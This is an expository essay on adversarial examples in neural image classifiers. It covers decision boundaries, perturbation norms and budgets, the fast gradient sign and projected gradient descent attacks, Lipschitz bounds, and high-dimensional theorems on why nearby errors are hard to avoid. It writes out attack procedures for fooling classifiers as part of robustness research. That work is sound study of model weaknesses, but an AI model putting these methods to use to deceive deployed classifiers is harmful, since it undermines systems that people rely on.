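# Adversarial examples and the difficulty of controlling neural-network decision boundaries in high-dimensional input spaces

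## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and the argument to be tested

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a picture of a peacock that an image-recognition network labels correctly, beside three altered copies that look the same to the human eye but that the network labels scorpion, Rottweiler and toaster.

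Networks that fail in this way can still have very high accuracy, the usual measure, which is the share of ordinary test images they label correctly. Researchers, including some who don't work on images, have spent more than a decade trying to explain why such accurate networks make errors on images so close to ones they label correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, regard the problem as a warm-up for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend. They point out that networks are still far less robust than human vision, and that ensuring the intended behaviour on every possible image and text may be even harder.

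### Inputs as points, labels as regions

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Suppose we want to sort apples from pears by height and width, so each fruit is a point on a plane. A simple classifier multiplies each measurement by a constant, adds the results and a third constant, and returns "apple" if the total is zero or more and "pear" otherwise. This rule divides the plane along a straight line. A neural network passes the measurements through several layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each, so it can divide the plane along a curve, and it may leave separate "pear" regions inside the apple side.

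A decision region is the set of all points that get the same label, and it may be in one piece or several. The decision boundary is the surface (on paper, the line) where regions with different labels meet. The classifier has a label for every point on the sheet, including combinations of height and width that no fruit ever had. Training uses a set of points with their correct labels and adjusts the constants until the network gets most of them right. The boundary's position between and beyond those points is a by-product of that fitting.

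Images work the same way, with more coordinates. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates. If every number runs from 0 to 1, the possible images form a cube with sides of length one. This cube is the input space, and the number of coordinates, d = 3,072, is the input dimension. A network for CIFAR-10 computes ten scores at each point and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary lies where the two highest scores tie.

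Unlike the sheet of paper, the input space of CIFAR-10 is too large to check completely. If the sheet is divided into 100 rows and 100 columns, it has 10,000 cells, and a computer can look up the label of each in an instant. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, each with 256 possible values. The test set contains 10,000 of the 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits.

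### Small changes and how to count failures

A change to an image is called a perturbation, written δ, and like the image it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Its size can be measured by the L2 norm, which is its straight-line length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), or by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm. On the sheet of paper, the points within the budget of a given fruit fill a disc under the L2 norm and a square under the L∞ norm.

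*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robust image classifiers, limits perturbations of CIFAR-10 images to 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. The L∞ limit lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The L2 limit allows a change of little more than two steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the image, or half the range if it is confined to a single value. Both limits are small compared with the average L2 distance between two points picked at random in the input cube, which is about 22 or 23.

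In most of the mathematics, an adversarial example is defined narrowly as an input x + δ that meets three conditions: δ is within the budget, the network labels x + δ incorrectly, and the correct label is still that of x. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the last condition should always hold, as Croce and colleagues explain, and do not check it case by case. Goodfellow (2018) notes that the community has no standard definition, and prefers a wider one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, regardless of the size of the change. This includes printed stickers on road signs and patterned spectacle frames, which people can easily see.

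Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly at every point within the budget. It is hard to compute. Under the L∞ budget, each coordinate can take up to 17 values, so a single test image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 neighbours. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. This means that the running time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Researchers instead estimate robust accuracy from above and below. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that changes the network's label to a wrong one. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but a better attack might succeed where another failed, so attacks yield only an upper estimate. A certificate is a proof that the network's label does not change anywhere in a stated set of inputs. Certificates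 yield a lower estimate, which is often much too low.

Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at the L∞ budget. The robust figure is an upper estimate, but it is exact here because accuracy can't fall below zero. Average-case failure is how often a network fails on inputs drawn from some distribution, such as photographs of the kind it was trained on, while worst-case failure is whether any input in a set makes it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, equates accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. The AI company DeepMind (2019) observed that the usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another measures average-case performance.

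### How researchers found the phenomenon

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli describe the belief that the field began with deep networks in 2014 as its main misconception.

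People were alarmed to discover how small a change could fool an otherwise excellent deep network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a common assumption in computer vision that a network that generalises well should give the same label to images very close to a training image, because a tiny change does not alter what a picture shows. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r, measured in L2, that made the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. On every network they studied, from small recognisers of handwritten digits to AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs, they found a misclassified copy of every image that was hard to tell from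 the original by eye. In one series, the network classified all of a set of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches after they were altered.

In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes. One of their digit networks had a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. Szegedy and colleagues described the adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever find. The adversarial examples also fooled other networks. Those made for this network produced an error rate of 20.3% on a smaller one, and a fair share of adversarial examples worked even on networks trained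 on a completely separate set of images.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with an attack that needs only one gradient calculation per image. They attributed the vulnerability to networks being too close to linear, whereas earlier speculation had attributed it to their complexity. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village that is convincing on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake at points where such data rarely occur.

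### What it would mean to control a boundary

Controlling a decision boundary means making it lie where the designer intends for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested. This is a worst-case standard, so a designer whose network errs on even one in a million of those inputs does not control the boundary over that set, though the network may be excellent for many purposes.

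Much then depends on the choice of set. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, argue that verification has to begin by defining the "legal inputs", those the model is supposed to classify correctly. A designer may leave some inputs out, just as many compilers have undefined behaviour on some inputs and engineers accept this. For an image classifier, the easiest set to write down is all points within the budget of some test image. Robust accuracy is measured on this set, but a guarantee over it does not extend to new photographs. A set closer to what most designers want would contain every picture of a cat or a truck that anyone might ever take, with all its near copies, but nobody can list that set. Goodfellow and Papernot add that the small balls around test images are themselves somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep them small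 so that people will agree on one label for the whole ball, but the true region of constant label is presumably larger and less regular. One could also demand control over the entire cube, but most of it looks like television static, which has no obvious intended label.

### The argument

Several claims from this literature, which different people have put forward separately, combine into one argument:

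1. Almost every input has a wrongly labelled input close by.
2. Designers cannot rely on training to move the boundary to where they want it.
3. A network's regions are too many for anyone to inspect one by one.
4. A finite sample of tests binds nothing about untested inputs.

Conclusion: testing cannot certify how a network behaves, and training cannot fully control it.

Premise 1 generalises what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Bastounis and colleagues report that, in experiments so far, the weakness is present in all convolutional networks (the usual design for images) and affects almost any image. The premise can be stated as a finding about the networks people have built so far or, more strongly, as a theorem about any accurate classifier in a high-dimensional space. Either way, it is a claim that the nearby error exists. Whether an attacker can find that error in practice is a separate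 question, which Bastounis and colleagues discuss as one of computability.

The evidence for premise 2 is largely a history of failed defences. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them. But "cannot rely on" might mean either that present methods fall short or that every method must. Goodfellow and colleagues' distinction between what a network can represent and what training will find is relevant here. Under the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough units in a single hidden layer can represent practically any function, including a robust one, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a training procedure will find that function.

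In premise 3, "regions" usually means linear regions, which are finer than decision regions. Many networks divide the input space into pieces and apply a single linear formula on each, and these pieces are the linear regions. Within any one of them, the network's behaviour can be worked out by algebra. If there were only a few thousand, someone could check them all instead of sampling.

In support of premise 4, Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Finding n failing inputs shows that at least n inputs fail, but a security guarantee requires knowing that at most n do. On a strict reading, the premise is that test results do not logically entail what the network does on untested inputs. On a broader reading, it is also that a sample cannot support any estimate of how often the network fails, which is a much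 stronger claim.

The conclusion's claim about testing depends on premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is needed because a complete inspection would make sampling unnecessary. Premise 1 rules out the objection that inputs close to tested ones can be presumed safe. The claim about training depends only on premises 1 and 2. If premise 2 holds only for current methods, adversarial examples would be a defect that better training might one day remove, even if testing could never prove that it had.

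## How a small change to an input flips the decision

The simplest classifier that can fail in this way is a linear one, like the rule for apples and pears. Its total, or score, is w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, one for each coordinate of the input x, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero.

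### The distance to a flat boundary

Changing the input x by δ adds w·δ to the score, whatever x is. The input reaches the boundary when w·δ cancels the score, so the distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest δ that does this.

Under the L2 norm, w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so the most efficient change points straight along w or straight against it. Under the L∞ norm, each coordinate may move by up to ε, and coordinate i can therefore contribute at most ε times the absolute value of its weight. The most efficient change moves every coordinate by the full ε, with the sign that pushes the score the desired way. This gives two distances:

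L2 distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

L∞ distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of w, and ‖w‖₁ is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Bastounis and colleagues prove the general rule that when the p-norm of the change is limited, the denominator is the q-norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose an input has d = 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is +1 or −1. The attacker may change each coordinate by 8/255, the usual L∞ budget. If every change has the sign of its weight, all the contributions add up and the score moves by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If each sign is instead chosen by a coin flip, most of the contributions cancel, and the score's movement has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. The two changes are the same size in both norms, and both would look like faint static.

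The ratio of 96 to 1.7 is about 55, the square root of 3,072, because d equal contributions with the same sign add up to d times one contribution, while d contributions with random signs typically add up to only √d times one. To flip the label of an image with a score of 50, a change with random signs would have to move the score 29 times as far as it typically does. A chosen change needs just over 4/255 per coordinate, about half the budget (ignoring the limits on legal pixel values).

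With unequal weights, the gap for L∞ changes is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most √d. For L2 changes it is √d whatever the weights are, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is usually nearly perpendicular to w. If we rotate the space so that w points along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between w and a random vector u of length 1 is u's first coordinate. The squared coordinates of u add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine's typical size is therefore 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. This means a random change is usually nearly parallel to the boundary. Using Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, Bastounis and colleagues show that the cosine is larger in size than d to the power −1/4 with probability at most 1/√d. For 3,072 coordinates,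 at most 1.8% of random directions come within about 82 degrees of w or its opposite, and the true share is far smaller.

### Random noise and the worst case

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a theorem about this geometry for linear classifiers with two classes. They compared the average L2 distance from an input to the boundary with the average noise radius, which is the largest radius at which a random point on a sphere around the input gets a different label with probability no more than some tolerance. For any tolerance below 1/12, the average noise radius is larger than the average distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to √d. With a tolerance of 1% and d = 3,072, the theorem's constants give a factor between 17 and 59. The theorem's only assumption about the data distribution is that the data are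 bounded, and it applies regardless of how the classifier was trained.

They also measured the gap on handwritten digits, with a linear classifier that separated fours from fives with 7% test error. After they scaled every image to length 1, the average adversarial change had length 0.08 and the tolerable random noise had length 0.97, about 12 times as much. For images with 784 pixels, like these, the theorem limits this ratio to between about 9 and 30. The average distance from one training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so the adversarial changes were also small compared with the difference between a four and a five.

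An attacker with only partial control over the direction of a change can still flip the decision with a small one. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions in a d-dimensional input space. The smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times the minimum for an unrestricted attacker. With 300 random directions and 3,072 dimensions, that is only about 3.2 times the minimum. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the √d gap to other kinds of noise, assuming a randomly chosen weight vector. It also extends the gap to classifiers whose boundary is only approximately flat near the input.

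### Does the linear argument prove too much?

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear calculation to explain why tiny changes to an input can affect a classifier's output. A digital image discards anything finer than one colour step, so a classifier should ignore changes below that precision. But if the d weights have average magnitude m, changing each coordinate by ε can move the score by εmd, which grows with d while ε stays fixed. They concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

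Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, objects that an input may also be further from the boundary in a larger space, because w and x both get longer with more coordinates and w·x may grow as well. If the score grows in proportion to d, the L∞ distance does not shrink. This is a fair criticism of arguments based only on the growth of w·δ. In the worked example, an attack that moves the score by 96 would not flip the decision for an image with a score of 1,000.

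Experiments show that linear models also suffer from adversarial examples, contrary to Dube's claim. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the signs of the weights raised the error rate to 99%. That would be a large change for a photograph, but digit images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked linear classifiers of all ten digits. One with a test error of 7.4% needed an average change of 0.062 per pixel to reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero, about the same as their small neural networks needed.

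These classifiers apply one linear formula to the whole input space, so each has only one linear region. Their failures therefore can't come from having many regions. So premise 1 of the argument, that almost every input has an error close by, does not depend on premise 3, that a network has too many regions to inspect.

### From a flat boundary to a network

A network's score is not a single weighted sum, but near any given input it usually behaves roughly like one. The gradient of the score f at x, written ∇f(x), is a list of d slopes, each of which is the rate at which the score changes as one coordinate increases. For a small change,

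f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

so the gradient does the job of the weight vector. With several classes, f can be the correct class's score minus a rival's. The distance formulas then give an estimate of how far the input is from the boundary with that rival, which is only as good as the approximation.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, also computes this gradient cheaply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies it to the loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y. The attack takes one step:

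δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes each coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. This is the best possible L∞ attack on a linear classifier with two classes. On a neural network it is an estimate based on the slopes at the original input, and often a good one. With a change of 0.25 per pixel, it made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 colour steps. The error rate varied by at most six percentage points across a sixteenfold range of budgets, which suggests that the slopes at the original image are a poor guide to what happens far from it.

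The natural remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues published an iterated version in 2016, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The form that became standard is projected gradient descent, by Madry and colleagues, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives as

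xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the budget back to the nearest point within it. Under the L∞ norm, this means that any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget, as *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes, rather than at the image itself. Different starting points can lead to different errors, so an attacker who fails once can try again. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs.

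The success of these attacks doesn't prove that networks are close to linear over the whole step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly on ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides input space into regions and is linear within each one. The paper's method finds every point where a straight line through input space passes from one region to another. The lines between images and their one-step adversarial copies crossed many regions, and typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. Under the simplest version of the linear explanation, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. The gradient along the lines also differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average.

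This refutes the claim that the network is linear between the two images. It does less damage to the weaker claim that the gradient at the original image predicts how much harm an attack does. That harm depends only on the slope along the line between the images, and the gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting that slope. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) tested the weaker claim on CIFAR-10 networks trained with several methods, using an attack budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, little more than one colour step. The average size of a network's gradients predicted almost exactly how often iterated attacks succeeded against it, regardless of training method.

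In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri prove that a small change to an input can flip the decision of a ReLU network with independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and layer widths that do not differ too much. They show that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around any given input, so a step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with high probability. The length of this step relative to the input is at most a constant times 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The constant grows with depth, and the result fails for very deep random networks because they compute an almost constant function, which has no decision boundary nearby. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear.

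### Bounding the sensitivity layer by layer

A successful attack gives a lower bound on a network's sensitivity to input changes, and the network's Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound. This constant is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. If the highest class score exceeds the runner-up by m, no input change with an L2 length below m/(√2 · L) can alter the label.

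Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers. A simple upper bound, which they trace to Szegedy and colleagues, takes the layers one at a time. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the most that W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. The ReLU step never increases the distance between two points. A network with K layers therefore satisfies

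L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the same bound covers convolutional layers. The bound takes little computation, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular such bound for large networks, but overly conservative.

The bound is loose because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Together, the two layers enlarge any input change by at most a factor of 10, but the bound is 100. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case where each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random relative to one another. The bound is then too large by a factor of about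 π for each ReLU step, or roughly 100 for a network with five layers. They note that real layers are not independent and may have several strong directions, so this is the largest improvement one could hope for.

A second source of slack is that L covers the entire input space, including regions that contain no photographs. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) bound the sensitivity only near a given input. Some neurons output zero throughout that neighbourhood, so their weights drop out of the calculation. This produced tighter bounds even for AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image networks.

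A small product bound proves that a network is insensitive to small input changes, but a large one may only mean that the bound is loose. Designers can keep the product small by limiting each layer's norm during training, but Bastounis and colleagues warn that this must reduce accuracy in some settings.

### Why the gradients are large

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied how gradients depend on the size of the input, and corrected the growth rate that Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted, because weights do not keep a fixed size as inputs are added. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs to the neuron, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much as they pass through the layers. In the worked example, the weights would then be ±1/√3,072 instead of ±1. The chosen change would move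 the score by about 1.7 instead of 96, and random signs would typically move it by only 0.03. The chosen change still has √d times the typical effect of random signs, but the damage from a fixed change per pixel now grows as √d instead of d. With random weights of this size, the typical score does not grow with d, so Dube's moving target stays fixed.

They proved that the same rate holds for ReLU networks of almost any layout, under assumptions that describe a network before training. The weights have mean zero and the standard starting variance, they are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron, and each ReLU step switches off half its inputs regardless of the weights. Each slope then shrinks as 1/√d, and the sum of the absolute slopes, which determines the damage from an L∞ attack, grows as √d. The theorem does not cover residual networks, a common design in which some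 connections skip layers.

Training breaks these assumptions, so they tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew as √d, as predicted, and the networks became more vulnerable. The enlarged images contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks rather than from a harder task. Stronger adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, weakened the dependence on d and eventually removed it, with some loss of accuracy.

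The linear account explains how many tiny changes add up to a large one, given the slopes, but not why training leaves a network with slopes that are large compared with the gap between its scores. One possible reason is the starting weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks may return to their initial behaviour away from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues point instead to the preference for nearly linear components such as ReLUs, which make networks easier to train.

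Fawzi and colleagues offer a third explanation, that a classifier may rely on the wrong feature. They made square images containing one vertical or one horizontal line, then very slightly brightened every pixel in the vertical images and darkened every pixel in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can't detect the line's direction, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels. A barely visible change in brightness then flips its answer. For images of two by two pixels, they found an equally accurate quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction by comparing pairs of pixels. However small the brightness difference between the classes, an attacker has to change the image by an L2 distance of about 0.71 to flip this classifier's answer, which is enough to alter the line itself.

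## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Large gradients explain why a given network is easy to fool, but a better network might not have them. Several groups have tried to prove the stronger claim that, for every classifier on a space with enough dimensions, almost every input has a nearby point that the classifier labels differently. Such a theorem about natural images would establish premise 1 in its strong form, and no improvement in training could remove the problem. The existing theorems all rest on the same geometric fact and differ mainly in what they assume about the data.

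### Concentration of measure

The points at distance 1 from the origin of a d-dimensional space form a sphere, whose equator is the set of points with first coordinate zero. On an ordinary globe, where d = 3, a random point is as likely to be far above the plane of the equator as just above it, but in high dimensions almost every point is close to that plane. A point's distance from the plane is the size of one coordinate of a random unit vector, so it is typically about 1/√d, like the cosine between a random change and the weight vector. For d = 3,072 that is 0.018, and about 95% of points lie within 0.036 of the plane.

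These points are still far from one another. The squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2(x·y), and the dot product of two random directions is close to zero, so two random points are about √2, or 1.41, apart. A typical point is also close to any equator chosen in advance, not just the one defined by the first coordinate.

Concentration of measure is the general form of this fact: many high-dimensional distributions put nearly all their probability close to any set that holds a fair share of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a standard bound for the half-sphere. The share of the sphere within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface, is at least

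1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, the bound is more than 98%. The isoperimetric inequality extends it to every set that covers at least half of the sphere, because at least as much of the sphere lies within ε of such a set as within ε of a half-sphere.

Much smaller sets behave similarly. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the sphere. These errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap centred on a pole. The height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the highest 1% of points begins at 2.33 × 0.018, or 0.042. The cap therefore reaches almost down to the equator, where nearly all the points are, and about 99% of the sphere lies within 0.084 of an error. If the classifier mislabels only one point in a million, the cap begins at 0.086, so cutting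 the error rate by a factor of ten thousand only about doubles the distance from the equator to the cap.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this reasoning on trained networks. They drew data points at random from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each point was equally likely to come from either sphere, and the task was to tell which one. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

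They attacked this network with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original length after every step to keep it on its sphere. All points on the inner sphere have the same correct label, so any point there that the network labels differently is an error on an input the data distribution could have produced. The attack found such errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The distances to these errors clustered tightly around their mean, so Gilmer and colleagues treat the mean as roughly the distance within which half of the points have an error.

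Pictures of the boundary show how this is possible. In a slice through the centre along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle between the spheres. In a slice spanned by two adversarial directions, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere. Random sampling almost never comes near such a slice. Dimension clearly mattered, since the same training procedure in fewer than 100 dimensions produced networks on which the attack eventually found no errors.

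Their theorem covers any classifier of these data. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half but below 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 99% it is 2.33. With n = 500, this gives a distance of 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. At one in ten million, the formula gives 0.23, a little more than the 0.18 that the attack measured.

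Gilmer and colleagues compared the formula with 60 networks of three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the errors were about as far away as the formula allows. On these data, the networks' boundaries were close to the best possible for their error rates, so a designer could make them more robust only by reducing ordinary errors.

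Unlike most results in this area, the theorem proves that real errors exist nearby. But it needs some errors to start from, and 500 dimensions do not force a classifier to make any. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a network that squares its hidden values instead of applying ReLUs. After rotation, its decision boundary is the set of points where

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it separates the spheres perfectly if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary. With only a million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million samples, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. A random point has some weight in every direction, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out, but an attacker can move the point towards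 the directions with the worst coefficients.

They also found that the theorem does not carry over directly to images. For MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. The set is everything on one side of a flat cut perpendicular to the direction in which digit images vary most. On the sphere, no direction varies more than another, so no cut can be this far from most of the data. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A theorem that holds for every error set of this size on MNIST cannot explain why the network's errors are that close, because it must also hold for the constructed set.

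### Theorems for any classifier

Other theorems don't assume that the classifier already makes errors, but they prove less. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example in which points on the northern half of a unit sphere belong to class A and those on the southern half to class B. A perfect classifier has its boundary at the equator, and in 3,072 dimensions a typical point is only 0.018 away from it. But moving a point across the equator also changes its correct label, so the classifier is still right and the new point is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense. The general theorems have the same limit, because they bound the distance to an input that the classifier labels differently, and that label may be correct.

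Shafahi and colleagues prove such a theorem for the cube in which images lie. They assume that each class c has a bounded probability density on the cube, and write U_c for its highest value, on a scale where data spread evenly over the whole cube have density 1. They also assume that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube, which can fail for only one class. Let T(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. A random image from class c is then either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

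1 − U_c · T(√(2π) · ε)

The proof starts with the region of the cube not labelled c, which fills at least half the cube's volume. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, at most a fraction T(√(2π) · ε) of the volume is further than ε from that region. An image of class c is safe from perturbations of size up to ε only if it lies in this remaining volume. Since the density of the class never exceeds U_c, at most a fraction U_c · T(√(2π) · ε) of its images can lie there.

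If two classes each fill their own half of the cube evenly, U_c is 2. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, at least 79% of the images then have another label within reach, and at a budget of 1 about 99% do. By comparison, two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are more than 22 apart. A related theorem covers attackers who may change a limited number of coordinates of their choice. For the same data, changing 150 of the 3,072 values is enough to reach another label for more than 99% of images. The guarantee for L∞ changes is much weaker, covering only about 6% of images at the usual budget of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues report that the bound is nearly exact for some sets, so this weakness isn't a flaw in the proof.

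The strength of the guarantee depends on U_c. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube that covers half the range of each colour value. Its density is 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the average distance between two random points in the whole cube. Natural images are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. If they lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, the density is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to every image, which gives the data some volume, though the density may still be enormous. They also point out that a classifier could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, but an attacker could then push images into that region.

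Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a more realistic assumption. They suppose that a generator produces each image from k hidden numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the hidden numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If no class holds more than half of the images, the probability that a change of size η or less alters the label is at least

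1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is more than 80%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the lists of hidden numbers, about √k, a change of 2L is relatively small when k is large and L is not. The relevant dimension is therefore k, the number of ways in which the images vary, rather than the number of pixels. This formula simplifies a tighter bound, which is exact when the boundary is flat in the space of hidden numbers and the smoothness limit is always reached. Classifiers that divide that space into many separate patches are less robust.

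The theorem extends to attacks that work on several networks. Szegedy and colleagues had seen such attacks in experiments. If two classifiers rarely disagree on generated images, most images have a single small change that alters both labels. Two accurate classifiers must rarely disagree, so under the model, accuracy alone is enough to produce this kind of transfer.

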